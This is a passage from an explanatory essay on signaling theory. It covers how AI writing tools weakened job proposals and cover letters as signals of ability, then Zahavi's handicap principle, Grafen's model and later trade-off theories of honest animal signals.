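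The combined gain of workers and employers falls by only 1 percent. Workers no longer spend time on proposals, and employers get less able workers at lower prices. In Spence's basic example, removing the signal would have made the two groups better off in total. Here the signal's benefits slightly outweighed the time workers spent on it, because it helped employers choose whom to hire.

Nobody measured ability directly, so a worker with time to spare might write long proposals and look able in the model. The link between effort and five-star ratings suggests that spare time doesn't fully explain the effort, but the 19 and 14 percent figures depend on the assumption that effort is easier for able workers.

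### What happened when the tool arrived

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of the same tool with data on 5.8 million bids for programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how much the distinctive words in a proposal overlapped with those in the job post. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, and they used it for about one in six of all bids in these categories. Workers who had previously tailored their proposals least gained the most from access. Those whose earlier tailoring was one standard deviation above average gained less than half as much as the average worker, so the gap between careful and careless applicants narrowed.

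The link between tailoring and callbacks (private chats that employers open with applicants) weakened by 51.8 percent, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers relied more on the platform's reputation score, whose link with callbacks strengthened by 22 percent.

Workers who wrote their own proposals lost out too. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36 percent for their bids, compared with 70 percent for bids written with the tool. Employers couldn't be sure who had used it, so they discounted everyone's proposals to some degree. Employers who had hired on the platform shortly before the tool arrived discounted proposals by 51 percent, compared with 29 percent for other employers.

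Yet Cui and colleagues found no detectable change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work. Bids and wages stayed the same too. At first sight this conflicts with the simulation:

| Outcome | Simulation by Galdin and Silbert | Rollout studied by Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Use of tailoring in hiring | None | Link with callbacks halved, link with offers gone |
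| Share of jobs filled | From 40.9 to 40.2 percent | No detectable change |
| Average winning bid | Down 5 percent | No detectable change |
| Hiring of the ablest fifth | Down 19 percent | Not measured |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | Up 14 percent | Not measured |

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the simulation also predicts almost no change in the number of jobs filled. In the simulation, losing the signal mainly changes who gets the jobs, and Cui and colleagues could not check this because they had no measure of ability. The stable share of finished jobs is only weak evidence that employers were choosing equally good workers.

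The two studies differ on wages, possibly for several reasons. The simulation removes the signal completely and compares two markets after everyone has adjusted their bids. In the rollout, tailoring still had some influence on callbacks, and workers had only five months to adjust. Galdin and Silbert also estimated their model on data from before ChatGPT, while the rollout data begin in January 2023, when workers could already use it. Employers had begun to discount tailored proposals by then, so the rollout data miss part of the decline.

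Real employers can also respond in ways the simulation leaves out, such as questioning applicants in a private chat. Cui and colleagues suggest that reputation partly replaced tailoring as a signal. But if Galdin and Silbert are right that visible characteristics explain little of the variation in ability, employers may have relied more on reputation without choosing better workers.

Relying on reputation also favors workers who already have one. Before ChatGPT, 71 percent of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's sample had never been hired on the platform. Cui and colleagues warn that college applicants and first-time job seekers may have less to offer in place of a written application.

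### Cover letters for first jobs

In *Labor market signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Some students, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the company rated each letter without knowing about the experiment.

Letters from students with access to ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. As on Freelancer.com, the weakest applicants gained the most. But recruiters were not significantly more likely to want to interview students who had used ChatGPT. With so few students, the estimate is compatible with both no effect and a doubling of the odds of a better interview rating.

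Abbas Nejad and colleagues attribute the result to which parts of the letters improved. ChatGPT helped with introductions and closings, but recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation. Students asked it for help describing their motivation, but with little success. ChatGPT cut errors by more than a third but used longer words, and recruiters found the letters no clearer. The students used GPT-3.5, the free version in spring 2024, so better models may have since removed the remaining differences.

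In an earlier experiment, in 2021, Emma Wiles and two colleagues gave some job seekers on an online platform a program that corrected their spelling and grammar. According to Cui and colleagues, the program improved their employment outcomes without making employers less satisfied. If correct spelling had been a costly signal of ability, employers should have been less satisfied with the workers who used the program. Correct spelling may instead have made it easier to see what an applicant could do. If so, making writing easier does harm only where employers were relying on the effort behind it.

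In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues had 401 recruiters rate some of the letters. Recruiters who knew that some applicants had used ChatGPT identified which ones correctly 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Others were told exactly which letters were written with its help. They did not mark those letters down, but they rated strong letters written without help higher than the recruiters who had to guess did. The difference from recruiters who were told nothing about ChatGPT was not statistically significant. The result for strong letters rests on only four letters, two written with ChatGPT and two without.

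Writing a good letter unaided may therefore still impress employers, but only if they can verify that the applicant had no help. Anyone can claim to have written a letter alone, and recruiters who can't detect ChatGPT have no reason to believe the claim. About half of the recruiters wanted to require applicants to disclose their use of ChatGPT, but recruiters who can't detect it would also be unable to tell who had complied.

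Abbas Nejad and colleagues also put their results into a model in which the best workers normally go to the best firms. When ChatGPT makes weak applicants look stronger, firms discount all letters, and some workers end up in the wrong jobs. The estimated loss is up to 0.8 percent, close to the 1 percent in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, although both figures depend on how the models represent hiring.

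Employers can still ask for signals that language models don't make easier to produce. In a Tuck School of Business article, Galdin suggests live interviews and tests, or hiring someone for the first 10 percent of a job before offering the rest. A freelancer who can't do the work would gain little from such a trial, because the employer would find out after the first tenth. But trials take the employer's time, and when about 60 people apply for a $150 job, few of them will get one.

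## Zahavi's handicap principle and Grafen's model

A peahen choosing a mate has much the same problem as an employer reading applications. She can see a peacock's train, the long plumes he raises into a fan during courtship, but she cannot see how healthy he is, and every peacock would benefit if she thought he was healthy. Charles Darwin argued that such ornaments evolve, despite the danger they bring, because females prefer males that have them, but he could not satisfactorily explain the preference. In 1930, the geneticist Ronald Fisher suggested that a preference can sustain itself. If most females prefer long trains, a female who mates with a long-trained male will have sons that other females prefer, even if long-trained males are no healthier than the rest.

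In *Mate Selection*, the biologist Amotz Zahavi (1975) proposed that females can judge a peacock's quality by his train because the train is a burden.

### Surviving the train

A long train makes a peacock more conspicuous to predators and may slow his escape. Zahavi called this burden a handicap. He reasoned that a peacock who reaches adulthood with such a train has passed a test that weaker males fail, and that a longer train is a harder test. A female would do better with an equally good male who had no train, but she cannot identify one, so she accepts some burden in return for assurance about her mate's quality.

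If Zahavi was right, ornaments and displays should burden males in whatever matters most to females. One of his examples is the kittiwake, a gull that fights fiercely for nest sites in the middle of the colony while safe sites elsewhere are empty. He suggested that these fights test how well a bird can compete for food. He offered such cases as possible explanations, not as proof.

Some invented numbers illustrate how the test would work. Half of all young males are strong and half are weak, and either kind may inherit a long train. Without a long train, 80 percent of strong males and 40 percent of weak males live long enough to mate. With one, the figures fall to 60 percent and 10 percent. A female therefore gets a strong mate two times in three if she picks a short-trained survivor, and six times in seven if she picks a long-trained one.

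### What the sons inherit

The biologist John Maynard Smith objected in 1976 that the female's sons may inherit the handicap along with the quality. Suppose, in the invented example, that offspring take after their father in strength and train length, except that daughters never grow a train. If the father has a long train rather than a short one, survival rises from 67 to 74 percent among daughters but falls from 67 to 53 percent among sons, so the sons lose more than the daughters gain.

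Zahavi himself had mentioned the harm to sons. He thought females would go on preferring handicapped males only as long as they gained more from the assurance than they lost from the handicap. A harsher test could make the gain exceed the loss. If a long train killed every weak male and spared 70 percent of strong ones, 70 percent of the long-trained males' sons would survive, a slightly higher share than among the sons of short-trained males. But if strength is inherited, weak males then become rare, and females gain less and less from the test.

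In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) review three early mathematical models of the idea, none of which supported it. In a model from 1976, any advantage to choosy females soon disappeared. Maynard Smith tried a version in which daughters inherited their father's quality without his ornament, but it also failed. Richard Dawkins objected that if females prefer handicaps as such, males should evolve with only one leg and one eye.

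### From a test to waste

In *The Cost of Honesty* (1977), Zahavi replied that his critics' models were too simple. Young or weak deer often grow small antlers or none, so a male's handicap can depend on his condition. Zahavi added that a handicap of a given size probably costs a strong male less than a weak one. If each male grows only what he can sustain, a large ornament indicates a strong male, and the cost of keeping the system honest can be very small.

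He also sketched how weak individuals could keep appearing. Suppose individuals with two different copies of a gene, *Aa*, do best, while those with *aa* survive but fail to raise young. *Aa* parents go on producing *aa* offspring, so a potential mate can never assume that an individual is not *aa*. If a marker killed *aa* individuals and slightly harmed all others, a potential mate could tell that any living bearer was not *aa*.

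Zahavi later made the much stronger claim that signals are reliable because they are costly, and that waste itself proves quality. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) quotes his 1997 book with Avishag Zahavi: "by wasting one proves conclusively that one has enough assets to waste and more." He applied this to all communication, even between the cells of one body. He also argued that signals evolve by a special process, "signal selection", which favors waste, whereas ordinary natural selection favors efficiency. According to Penn and Számadó, he never explained how signal selection works.

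### Grafen's model

*Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) models the handicap principle as a game between males and females. A male has a quality *q*, which he cannot change and females cannot see. He sends a signal of strength *a*, and females infer from it that his quality is *p*. A stronger signal lowers his fitness, and a higher *p* raises it. A female loses fitness if she rates a male too high or too low.

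In equilibrium, every male sends the signal that is best for him given how females interpret signals, and females interpret them correctly. Males do not need to reason about their signals. Grafen says that they choose them in the sense that natural selection could have produced a different rule linking signal to quality.

The following illustration replaces Grafen's general functions with simple ones. A male survives to mate with probability *q* to the power *a*, his mating success is proportional to *a*, and his fitness is the product of the two:

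fitness = *a* × *q*ᵃ

Each additional unit of signal cuts the chance of survival by half for a male with a quality of 0.5 and by 30 percent for a male with a quality of 0.7. Fitness is highest when the signal *a* equals 1/ln(1/*q*), where *q* is the male's quality. This is about 1.44 for the first male and 2.80 for the second.

| Male and signal | Survival | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality, own best signal of 1.44 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
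| Low quality, copying 2.80 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| High quality, own best signal of 2.80 | 0.37 | 1.03 |
| High quality, dropping to 1.44 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

Copying the stronger signal would nearly double the low-quality male's mating success, but it would cut his survival by more than half. Neither male gains by sending the other's signal, so females can tell the two males apart.

When each male sends his own best signal, both have the same probability of survival, about 0.37. The equilibrium cost, which is what an honest sender loses by signaling, therefore does not indicate quality. The low-quality male does not copy the high-quality male's signal because of the cost of deception, which is the fitness he would lose by misstating his type, here 0.13.

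The stronger signal lowers each male's chance of survival by a little over 0.22, which is 61 percent of the low-quality male's chance but 38 percent of the high-quality male's. The proportion matters because a male has to be alive to benefit from being attractive.

### How the signals rise with quality

In Grafen's general condition, *w*₁ is the negative change in a male's fitness from a little more signal, and *w*₂ is the positive change from a little more perceived quality. The ratio −*w*₁/*w*₂ is the rise in perceived quality that would just make up for a little more signal. The condition is that this ratio must be smaller for better males. This is Spence's single-crossing condition with perceived quality in place of the wage.

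The same ratio determines how females interpret signals. At a male's best signal, a little more would cost him exactly as much as he would gain from the better impression. If *P*(*a*) is the quality that females infer from signal *a*, then

*P*′(*a*) = −*w*₁/*w*₂

where both *p* and *q* are set equal to *P*(*a*), because females are right in equilibrium. As in the version of Spence's model with a continuous range of types, the worst male sends the weakest possible signal, and the equation gives every other male's signal from there.

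Grafen's own example uses the fitness function *p*ʳ*q*ᵃ. A higher *r* means choosier females, roughly as if each female picked the best of *r* + 1 males at random. If the worst male has quality *q*₀ and the weakest signal is 1, a male of quality *q* sends

*A*(*q*) = 1 + *r* × ln(ln *q*₀ / ln *q*)

With *r* = 3 and *q*₀ = 0.2, this formula gives the following values:

| Quality | Signal | Survival |
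|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.21 |

Fitness rises with quality, but survival first falls and then rises. The best males survive only slightly more often than the worst, and males of intermediate quality survive least often. A biologist who compared only survival and ornament size could find almost any relationship between them.

Males signal more when the population includes some of very low quality. If the lowest quality is 0.01 instead of 0.2, the signal of a male with quality 0.8 rises from 6.9 to 10.1, and his survival falls from 0.21 to 0.11. As in Spence's example with three groups of workers, each male has to deter the one just below him from copying him, so adding lower levels of quality raises every signal above them.

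### Why biologists accepted the principle

Grafen also reasoned in the opposite direction. He began with an equilibrium in which better males signal more and showed what must be true of it:

1. Females could evolve a different way of interpreting the signal. If they have no reason to do so, they must already be inferring quality correctly.
2. Females rate a male more highly if he signals more. If he still does not gain by signaling more, the additional signal must cost him something.
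3. Better males nevertheless signal more. An additional unit must therefore cost them less, relative to what it gains them, than it costs worse males.

This argument depends on very little biological detail, and Grafen concluded that any character that signals quality in this way must be a handicap. He applied the model to the roaring of red deer and to antelope that leap high while fleeing a lion. A leap slows the antelope, and the delay is more dangerous for a poor runner, so a high leap could persuade the lion to chase another animal. Grafen did not claim that this is why antelope leap. "Zoology is not an armchair subject," he wrote, and the model showed only that the explanation was coherent.

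Critics had used mathematical models to argue that the handicap principle was incoherent. Grafen's working model therefore carried great weight, especially as he declared that it vindicated Zahavi's major claims. Penn and Számadó report that Maynard Smith publicly apologized to Zahavi at a meeting of the Royal Society. Dawkins withdrew his earlier scepticism in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*, and the evolutionary theorist William Hamilton suggested the name "Zahavi–Grafen Principle". In an interview published by Web of Stories, Maynard Smith said that Zahavi himself did not believe formal mathematical models illuminated anything.

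Part of the enthusiasm came from reversing Grafen's logic. He showed that honest signals of quality are costly at the margin under his assumptions, not that costly signals are honest. For example, buyers would learn nothing about a lathe from the trade association's gold seal, however much the seal cost. Grafen wrote that a signal could not work if it were equally costly to good and bad males. But he also wrote that the signal "is selected because it reduces the fitness of its bearer", and then explained that it reduces one component of fitness and more than makes up for this in another.

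### The resemblance to Spence's model

Spence's workers and Grafen's males solve the same problem. Schooling corresponds to the ornament, ability to quality, and the wage to success with females.

Grafen cited Spence but compared his model mainly with one by John Riley, in which sellers of better goods advertise more and charge higher prices. He thought that studying either model would reveal little about the other, because a buyer pays the price to the seller, whereas a female pays a male nothing for his quality. Penn and Számadó consider Grafen's model nearly identical to Spence's and think he underestimated the similarity. They seem right about the sender. Workers and males both weigh the cost of a stronger signal against the reward for a better impression, whoever provides the reward.

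Grafen's argument assumes from the start that better males signal more, so it describes signals that reveal quality without showing that such signals must evolve. Spence's work makes this limit easier to see, because employers and workers in his model can settle into a pooling equilibrium, in which workers of different ability send the same signal.

### Which of Zahavi's claims the model supports

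The model supports Zahavi's 1977 proposal that males adjust their ornaments to their condition, that a given ornament burdens a weak male more than a strong one, and that females can judge quality by it. Grafen believed this was mainly what Zahavi had meant all along. Penn and Számadó treat it as a separate hypothesis and note that Zahavi never agreed with Grafen's reading. The model does not support Zahavi's 1975 survival test, in which males carry the handicap whatever their quality. Grafen did not regard models of that test as signaling models.

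The model also does not show that waste makes a signal reliable. In the illustration, the high-quality male would survive more often with a weaker signal of 1.44, but his fitness would fall from 1.03 to 0.86, so he spends no more than is worthwhile for him. His spending is wasteful only in the sense that the lathe owner's week-long trial was, because he could attract the same mates without risking his life if females could see quality directly. Waste in this sense does not explain why the low-quality male sends a weaker signal, since he gives up just as much of his survival as the high-quality male does. Penn and Számadó add that Grafen's equations restrict only the cost of additional signal, not the total cost to males in equilibrium, which is one of their reasons for rejecting the handicap principle altogether.

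Zahavi's claim that signals must be honest holds only on average. Grafen imagined a second group of males for whom signaling is less of a handicap than it is for other males of the same quality. They signal as strongly as better males do, and females who cannot tell the two apart treat them alike. Females go on using the signal as long as such cheats are uncommon, but each cheat makes it a little less informative. The model also covers only signals that the sender uses to try to make a better impression than the truth might warrant. Worker bees that share a mother and father have no conflict of interest, so they can tell each other where food is without needing a handicap to make the message credible.

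Maynard Smith's objection about sons remained open. Grafen considered females whose benefit depends on how well their mate survives after paying for his signal. In his example, a male with quality 0.8 then signals 4.4 instead of 6.9 and survives with probability 0.37 instead of 0.21, and females can still infer his quality. But this version has no genetics. In a companion paper, Grafen added genes for the male's signal and the female's preference. Choosy females had more young, but the environment alone determined a male's quality, so sons could not inherit it. Penn and Számadó point to a later model by Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson, in which females want mates that survive well after signaling. That model had a signaling equilibrium only if females did not bear the cost of the males' signals.

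## The case for trade-offs instead of costs

Biologists have used the word "cost" both for the equilibrium cost, which a strong peacock bears by growing a long train, and for the cost of deception, which a weak peacock avoids by growing a shorter one.

The cost to honest signalers can differ greatly from the loss that deters dishonest ones. The deposit on the lathe costs an honest owner $450 on average, while a dishonest owner who left the same deposit would end up $2,100 worse off. A $5,000 gold seal would cost honest owners much more, and dishonest owners would buy it too.

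Since the 1990s, several biologists have argued that the cost of deception keeps signals honest and that the cost honest signalers bear at equilibrium is irrelevant. If they are right, researchers who measured that equilibrium cost were measuring the wrong thing.

### When honesty costs nothing

Hurd (1995), in *Communication in Discrete Action–Response Games*, studied the smallest game in which communication is possible. A sender is in a high or a low state and chooses between two acts. The receiver sees the act but not the state, and accepts or rejects the sender. Acceptance is worth *V* to every sender, but the receiver wants to accept only senders in the high state. Suppose the receiver accepts anyone who chooses the first act, and let *C* be what that act costs a sender over and above the other one. Honest signaling is stable if

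*C*(low) > *V* > *C*(high)

These are the two inequalities from the sale of the lathe, with the same gain for both types. They set a maximum on what the act costs a high sender but no minimum, so the act can be free or even profitable. Suppose the week's trial of the lathe also produces parts. The owner of a sound lathe would spend $700 and sell the parts for $1,000, while the owner of a faulty lathe would spend $7,000 and produce only scrap. The trial would earn the owner of the sound lathe $300 before any buyer made an offer, and it would still deter the owner of the faulty one.

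Hurd's example is a bird that catches insects in the air. If a long tail improves flight, strong males gain from growing one whether or not females are watching. The tail can still distinguish them from weak males if weak males do better by spending their resources on something else, such as the immune system. Hurd also found the opposite case, in which the act costs high senders something but costs low senders less than *V*. Low senders then copy it, as the owner of the faulty lathe did with the two-day trial, so a cost to honest senders is not enough to make a signal honest.

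Hurd had two reservations. Biologists usually reserve the word "signal" for a trait that evolved in order to communicate. A tail that improves flight might have evolved even without females to impress, so by that definition it is only a "cue". He also thought that honest signals that don't reduce the sender's fitness were unlikely where quality and signals vary continuously, as they do in Grafen's model. A male can exaggerate a continuous signal by a millimeter, whereas a liar with only two signals to choose from has to make a large jump, which can greatly reduce his fitness whatever the signal does to an honest sender's.

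Szabolcs Számadó and colleagues count a 2001 paper by Michael Lachmann, Számadó and Carl Bergstrom among those showing that honest signals need not cost honest senders anything, and that such a cost could not keep them honest.

### Why a better male may pay more

Biologists often state Grafen's condition in terms of costs alone: a small increase in the signal must cost a better male less. Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, quote an example from the biologist Thomas Getty (2006). A high-quality peacock with 100 eyespots on his train should be able to add one more at less risk to his survival than a poor-quality peacock with 100. Getty pointed out that this rule assumes that benefits and costs add up, as a wage and a school fee do, whereas survival and mating success multiply.

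In the earlier illustration of Grafen's model, the stronger signal lowers the better male's chance of survival by 0.230 and the other male's by 0.225. The better male loses slightly more, but signaling is still honest because he loses a smaller share of his chance. For signaling to be honest, the net gain in fitness from one more eyespot has to rise with quality. Getty advised his colleagues to stop trying to measure differences in signaling costs and instead study how animals divide their efforts between survival and reproduction, as they would when studying any other trait.

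Penn and Számadó reject the handicap principle altogether. They argue that researchers tested it by measuring what honest signals cost, often in energy, and hardly ever tested Grafen's model. Finding that a signal is both costly and honest does not show that it is honest because it is costly. Számadó and colleagues compare the mistaken inference to concluding that Jack, who is sunburned, must have been to Egypt because Jill got sunburned there.

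### What honesty leaves free

*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) derives a general formula for the trade-offs that can keep a continuous signal honest. In the model, a sender asks a receiver for an amount *z* of some resource. For example, a chick begs its parent for food, and its hidden quality *q* is its hunger. A parent who knew *q* would give the chick the amount *ẑ*, but the chick would benefit from more. Let *B* be the chick's benefit from the food, and *T* the total of all other effects that begging for that amount has on its fitness. The chick's fitness is then *B* + *T*, and honesty requires this sum to be highest when the chick asks for exactly *ẑ*.

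To find out which functions *T* achieve this, Számadó and colleagues expand *T* around the honest request. That means writing it as a level, a slope, a curvature and further terms that matter only farther away:

*T*(*q*, *z*) = *D*(*q*) − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + ε)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

- *D*(*q*) is the level. It is what an honest sender of quality *q* gains or loses by signaling, apart from the receiver's response. If it is negative, the signal is costly.
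- *B*′(*ẑ*) is what a little more food would be worth to a chick that already gets *ẑ*. The slope of *T* has to cancel it exactly, so that asking for slightly more brings no net gain.
- *B*″(*ẑ*) is the rate at which the value of additional food changes, and ε is any positive number. This term makes the honest request a peak in the chick's fitness and not a low point.
- Honesty does not restrict the remaining terms.

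Adding the benefit *B* gives

*B* + *T* = *B*(*ẑ*) + *D*(*q*) − ε(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

Honesty therefore fixes the slope of *T* and limits its curvature, but leaves its level free. *D*(*q*) does not depend on what the chick asks for, so it cannot influence the request.

For example, suppose *z* units of food are worth 10*z* − *z*² to a chick. It would like 5 units, but its parent would give it 3. Then *B*′(*ẑ*) is 4 and ½*B*″(*ẑ*) is −1. If ε is 1, the squared term disappears and *T* = *D* − 4(*z* − 3).

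| Units asked for | Benefit from food | Fitness if *D* = −12 | Fitness if *D* = 0 | Fitness if *D* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 20 | 32 |
| 3 | 21 | 9 | 21 | 33 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 20 | 32 |

The honest request is best at all three levels. When *D* is −12, silence has no cost and each unit asked for costs 4, so an honest chick's cost is 12. According to Számadó and colleagues, Grafen concluded that honest signals must be costly because he made assumptions of this kind. In his model, costs rise steadily with the signal, and the lowest type sends no signal and has no cost. Without these assumptions, the equilibrium cost can be positive, zero or negative. In one example, which Számadó and colleagues admit seems unrealistic, it rises and falls in waves as quality increases.

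But a "free" signal in this sense may still have a cost compared with silence. When *D* is 0 or 12, a silent chick receives a bonus of 12 or 24, and an honest chick gives up 12 of it by begging. The unrestricted terms also allow signals that cost nothing even compared with silence. But because fitness must fall when an honest sender exaggerates slightly, a somewhat weaker signal must then be beneficial in itself. For example, a tail might improve a bird's flight up to a certain length and hamper it beyond that. A male who grew it just long enough to cancel the early gain would have no net cost, but would still lose fitness by growing it longer.

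If even a weak signal is a burden, honest senders must bear some burden. It may be very small, though, if it rises steeply only near the signal level that matches the sender's quality. According to Számadó and colleagues, earlier theorists had already found a version of Grafen's model in which honest males bear almost no burden. Field biologists would have to test whether real ornaments work this way.

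When survival and mating success multiply, the level and slope are no longer independent, because a larger *D* requires a steeper slope. Számadó and colleagues still find honest equilibria with free and profitable signals. Their method starts from an honest equilibrium, so it does not show that evolution will reach one or rule out other equilibria in which some senders lie. Because the later terms are unrestricted, the conditions also rule out only small exaggerations, and large ones might still benefit the sender.

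### The Budapest experiment

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested the argument on 196 students at Corvinus University of Budapest. In each round, half of the players were senders and half were receivers. A computer made half of the senders high-quality and half low-quality, and told only the senders. Each sender chose one of two meaningless symbols, and a receiver who saw the symbol decided whether to hand over a resource. Senders earned 1,200 forints if they got the resource. Receivers earned 1,200 forints for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing it to a low-quality one. Everyone then learned the sender's type and drew a new role.

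The symbols had different prices, and the nine treatments combined two variations. High-quality senders either paid 100 forints for the "strong" symbol, got it free or received 100 forints for using it. The strong symbol also differed from the weak one in one of three ways:

- It cost no more than the weak one.
- It cost both types 1,500 forints more.
- It cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more and high-quality senders only 200 more.

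Only the last of these satisfies Hurd's condition, because the prize of 1,200 lies between 200 and 1,500. Each group of students played three of the nine treatments for 20 rounds each.

| Treatments | Honest signals (%) | Receivers acting on the signal (%) | Correct decisions by receivers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality senders receive 100 | 59.4 | 55.6 | 54.8 |
| Strong symbol free for them | 57.0 | 55.3 | 52.7 |
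| High-quality senders pay 100 | 60.3 | 56.6 | 51.5 |
| No added cost | 49.1 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| Same added cost for both types | 55.9 | 51.1 | 51.8 |
| Higher added cost for low-quality senders | 71.0 | 66.4 | 58.1 |

Honesty was highest when the added cost differed between types, and receivers did better than chance only in that case. The cost of the strong symbol to high-quality senders made no statistically significant difference. Honesty also increased with practice. In the last rounds of the treatments where the added cost differed between types, about 65 percent of high-quality senders used the strong symbol, and more than 90 percent of low-quality senders used the weak one.

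When the strong symbol cost both types 1,500 forints more, nobody could profit from using it. High-quality senders still used it more often than low-quality senders. Számadó and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to tell the truth. Players also kept changing roles, so they may have wanted an honest system because it would benefit them as receivers.

The experiment supports Hurd's condition, but it is a weak test of whether equilibrium costs matter. The payment to or from high-quality senders was only 100 forints, a twelfth of the prize, while the added cost was as much as 1,500. A larger equilibrium cost might have had a visible effect.

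The cost in Hurd's sense also never varied across the key treatments. High-quality senders who received 100 forints for the strong symbol would have received 300 for the weak one, so choosing the strong one still cost them 200. They gave up the same amount when the strong symbol was free and when they had to pay for it. The experiment did not include a symbol that high-quality senders would have chosen even if nobody had seen it.

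Számadó and colleagues also take the handicap principle to predict honesty when both symbols cost high-quality senders 100 forints and low-quality senders nothing. The strong symbol then cost each sender no more than the weak one, so Grafen would not have expected honesty either. The students' failure to signal honestly in this treatment is evidence only against a version of the principle in which any payment by honest senders is enough to ensure honesty.

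### Signaling trade-off theory

In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó and colleagues propose replacing both the handicap principle and "costly signaling" with what they call signaling trade-off theory. A trade-off exists when an animal cannot have more of one thing without having less of another. Survival and mating success both add to a male's fitness, so neither is a cost, but he has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Signals are honest when trade-offs differ so that high-quality senders gain more fitness than low-quality ones from the same additional investment.

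The theory also separates what an animal invests in a signal from what it loses in fitness. A bird may use a lot of energy to grow its plumage and still gain fitness if the plumage brings it more offspring over its lifetime. Számadó and colleagues complain that researchers have often treated energy use as if it were a loss of fitness.

They expect deception where the trade-off is the same for both types. If an edible butterfly can produce the wing pattern of a toxic species with the same trade-off as the toxic species, predators cannot rely on the pattern. Deception should also appear when a trade-off disappears. An animal about to die has no future to protect, so it can put all its resources into attracting a mate. Fromhage and Henshaw mention fruit flies that court more when they have parasites, and male sticklebacks whose colors become brighter when they are short of food. Számadó and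 colleagues report that many studies, but not all, support this idea of terminal investment.

Another prediction is that dishonest signals cost as much as honest ones, which researchers could test by comparing the two in the same species. The central prediction, that every honest communication system contains a trade-off that differs between types, is much harder to refute. Számadó and colleagues say that such trade-offs can be hard to see, for example in gossip or advertising, so a researcher who failed to find one could always suppose that it was hidden.

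They also call differential trade-offs sufficient for honesty, but the difference has to be large enough. If the strong symbol in Budapest had cost low-quality senders 1,000 forints more and high-quality senders 200 more, the trade-offs would have differed, but a low-quality sender who was believed would still have profited from lying.

Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2023) presented an early version of the theory in *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals* and hoped that trade-offs would help connect biology with economics. The later paper presents a break with economic signaling models as one of the theory's advantages. But Spence's single-crossing condition, like Grafen's, already describes a trade-off that differs between types of signaler.

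### Costly signaling without handicaps

Some authors accept that honest signaling need not cost the sender much but still call it costly signaling, meaning that lying is costly. Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, discusses signals that stay honest because other animals punish bluffers. Two well-known overviews had not counted these as costly signals, partly on the grounds that the honest signal itself must be costly. Fraser replied that this requirement fits only some versions of the theory. Jay Biernaskie and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the fundamental point of the theory is the potential cost of faking a signal, even where honest senders bear very little cost.

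Even *Why does costly signalling evolve* (Számadó and Penn, 2015) summarized the handicap hypothesis as the idea that low-quality individuals cannot bear the cost of dishonest signals, which emphasizes the cost to cheats. But the old names do cause confusion. Számadó and colleagues quote a 2025 paper that calls differences in costs or benefits between types "handicap mechanisms", although Zahavi's handicap was a burden on honest senders.

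Fromhage and Henshaw keep the term "costly signal" but drop "handicap". In their balance model, each male divides a limited budget of resources between his signal and his survival. His fitness is his mating success multiplied by his viability, so raising whichever is lower adds more to his fitness than raising the other by the same amount. A male with a larger budget will therefore usually put more into both, and females can judge his budget by his signal alone.

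In one example, a male who spends *u* of his budget on the signal has a mating success of 1.5*u* − 0.7*u*², and his viability equals the rest of the budget. His fitness is the product of the two. A male with a budget of 1 does best by spending 0.43 on his signal, and a male with a budget of 2 by spending 0.69. If fitness were the sum instead, both males would spend 0.36, and females could not tell from the signal which male had the larger budget.

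Grafen assumed that the same signal harms a worse male more, and the model explains why. An additional eyespot may take the same amount of resources from every peacock, but it takes a larger share of a poor peacock's budget. He can copy a better male's train only by taking resources away from his own survival. Honest males in the model also spend resources on their signals, but because that is the best use of their budget.

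Honesty can still fail in the balance model. If each additional investment in survival brings a much larger return than the one before, males with large budgets may put more into survival and signal less than males with small budgets. Fromhage and Henshaw consider this unlikely when the investment raises the chance of reaching adulthood, which cannot exceed 1. They are less sure when it lengthens adult life, which has no such limit. Their model also takes female preferences as given. It does not let males change their investment during their lives, so it does not cover the fruit flies and sticklebacks that signal more when they are in trouble.

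The dispute over Grafen's condition is therefore mostly about words. His defenders and critics agree that cheating must bring no net benefit, and their models use the same comparison of added benefits and costs. Zahavi's claim that waste itself makes a signal reliable is substantive, and these models don't support it. How large a cost honest animals bear for their signals is also a question of fact, and the answer may differ between species.

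### Peacocks and widowbirds

If the peacock's train is a handicap, it ought to get in his way. Számadó and colleagues cite studies by Graham Askew in 2014 and by Thavarajah and colleagues in 2016, which found that the train does not hamper the bird's movement. Számadó and colleagues even report that peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones.

These results contradict the popular idea that the train leaves the bird barely able to escape, but they do not show that the train has no drawbacks. It may still attract predators or take resources to grow. Comparing different males can also be misleading, because males in good condition may have both long trains and strong flight muscles. Biologists explain this with houses and cars. Money spent on a house cannot also buy a car, yet people with large houses tend to have expensive cars, because they have more money. To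 measure how much a train burdens a bird, a researcher would have to change the train's length on the same bird.

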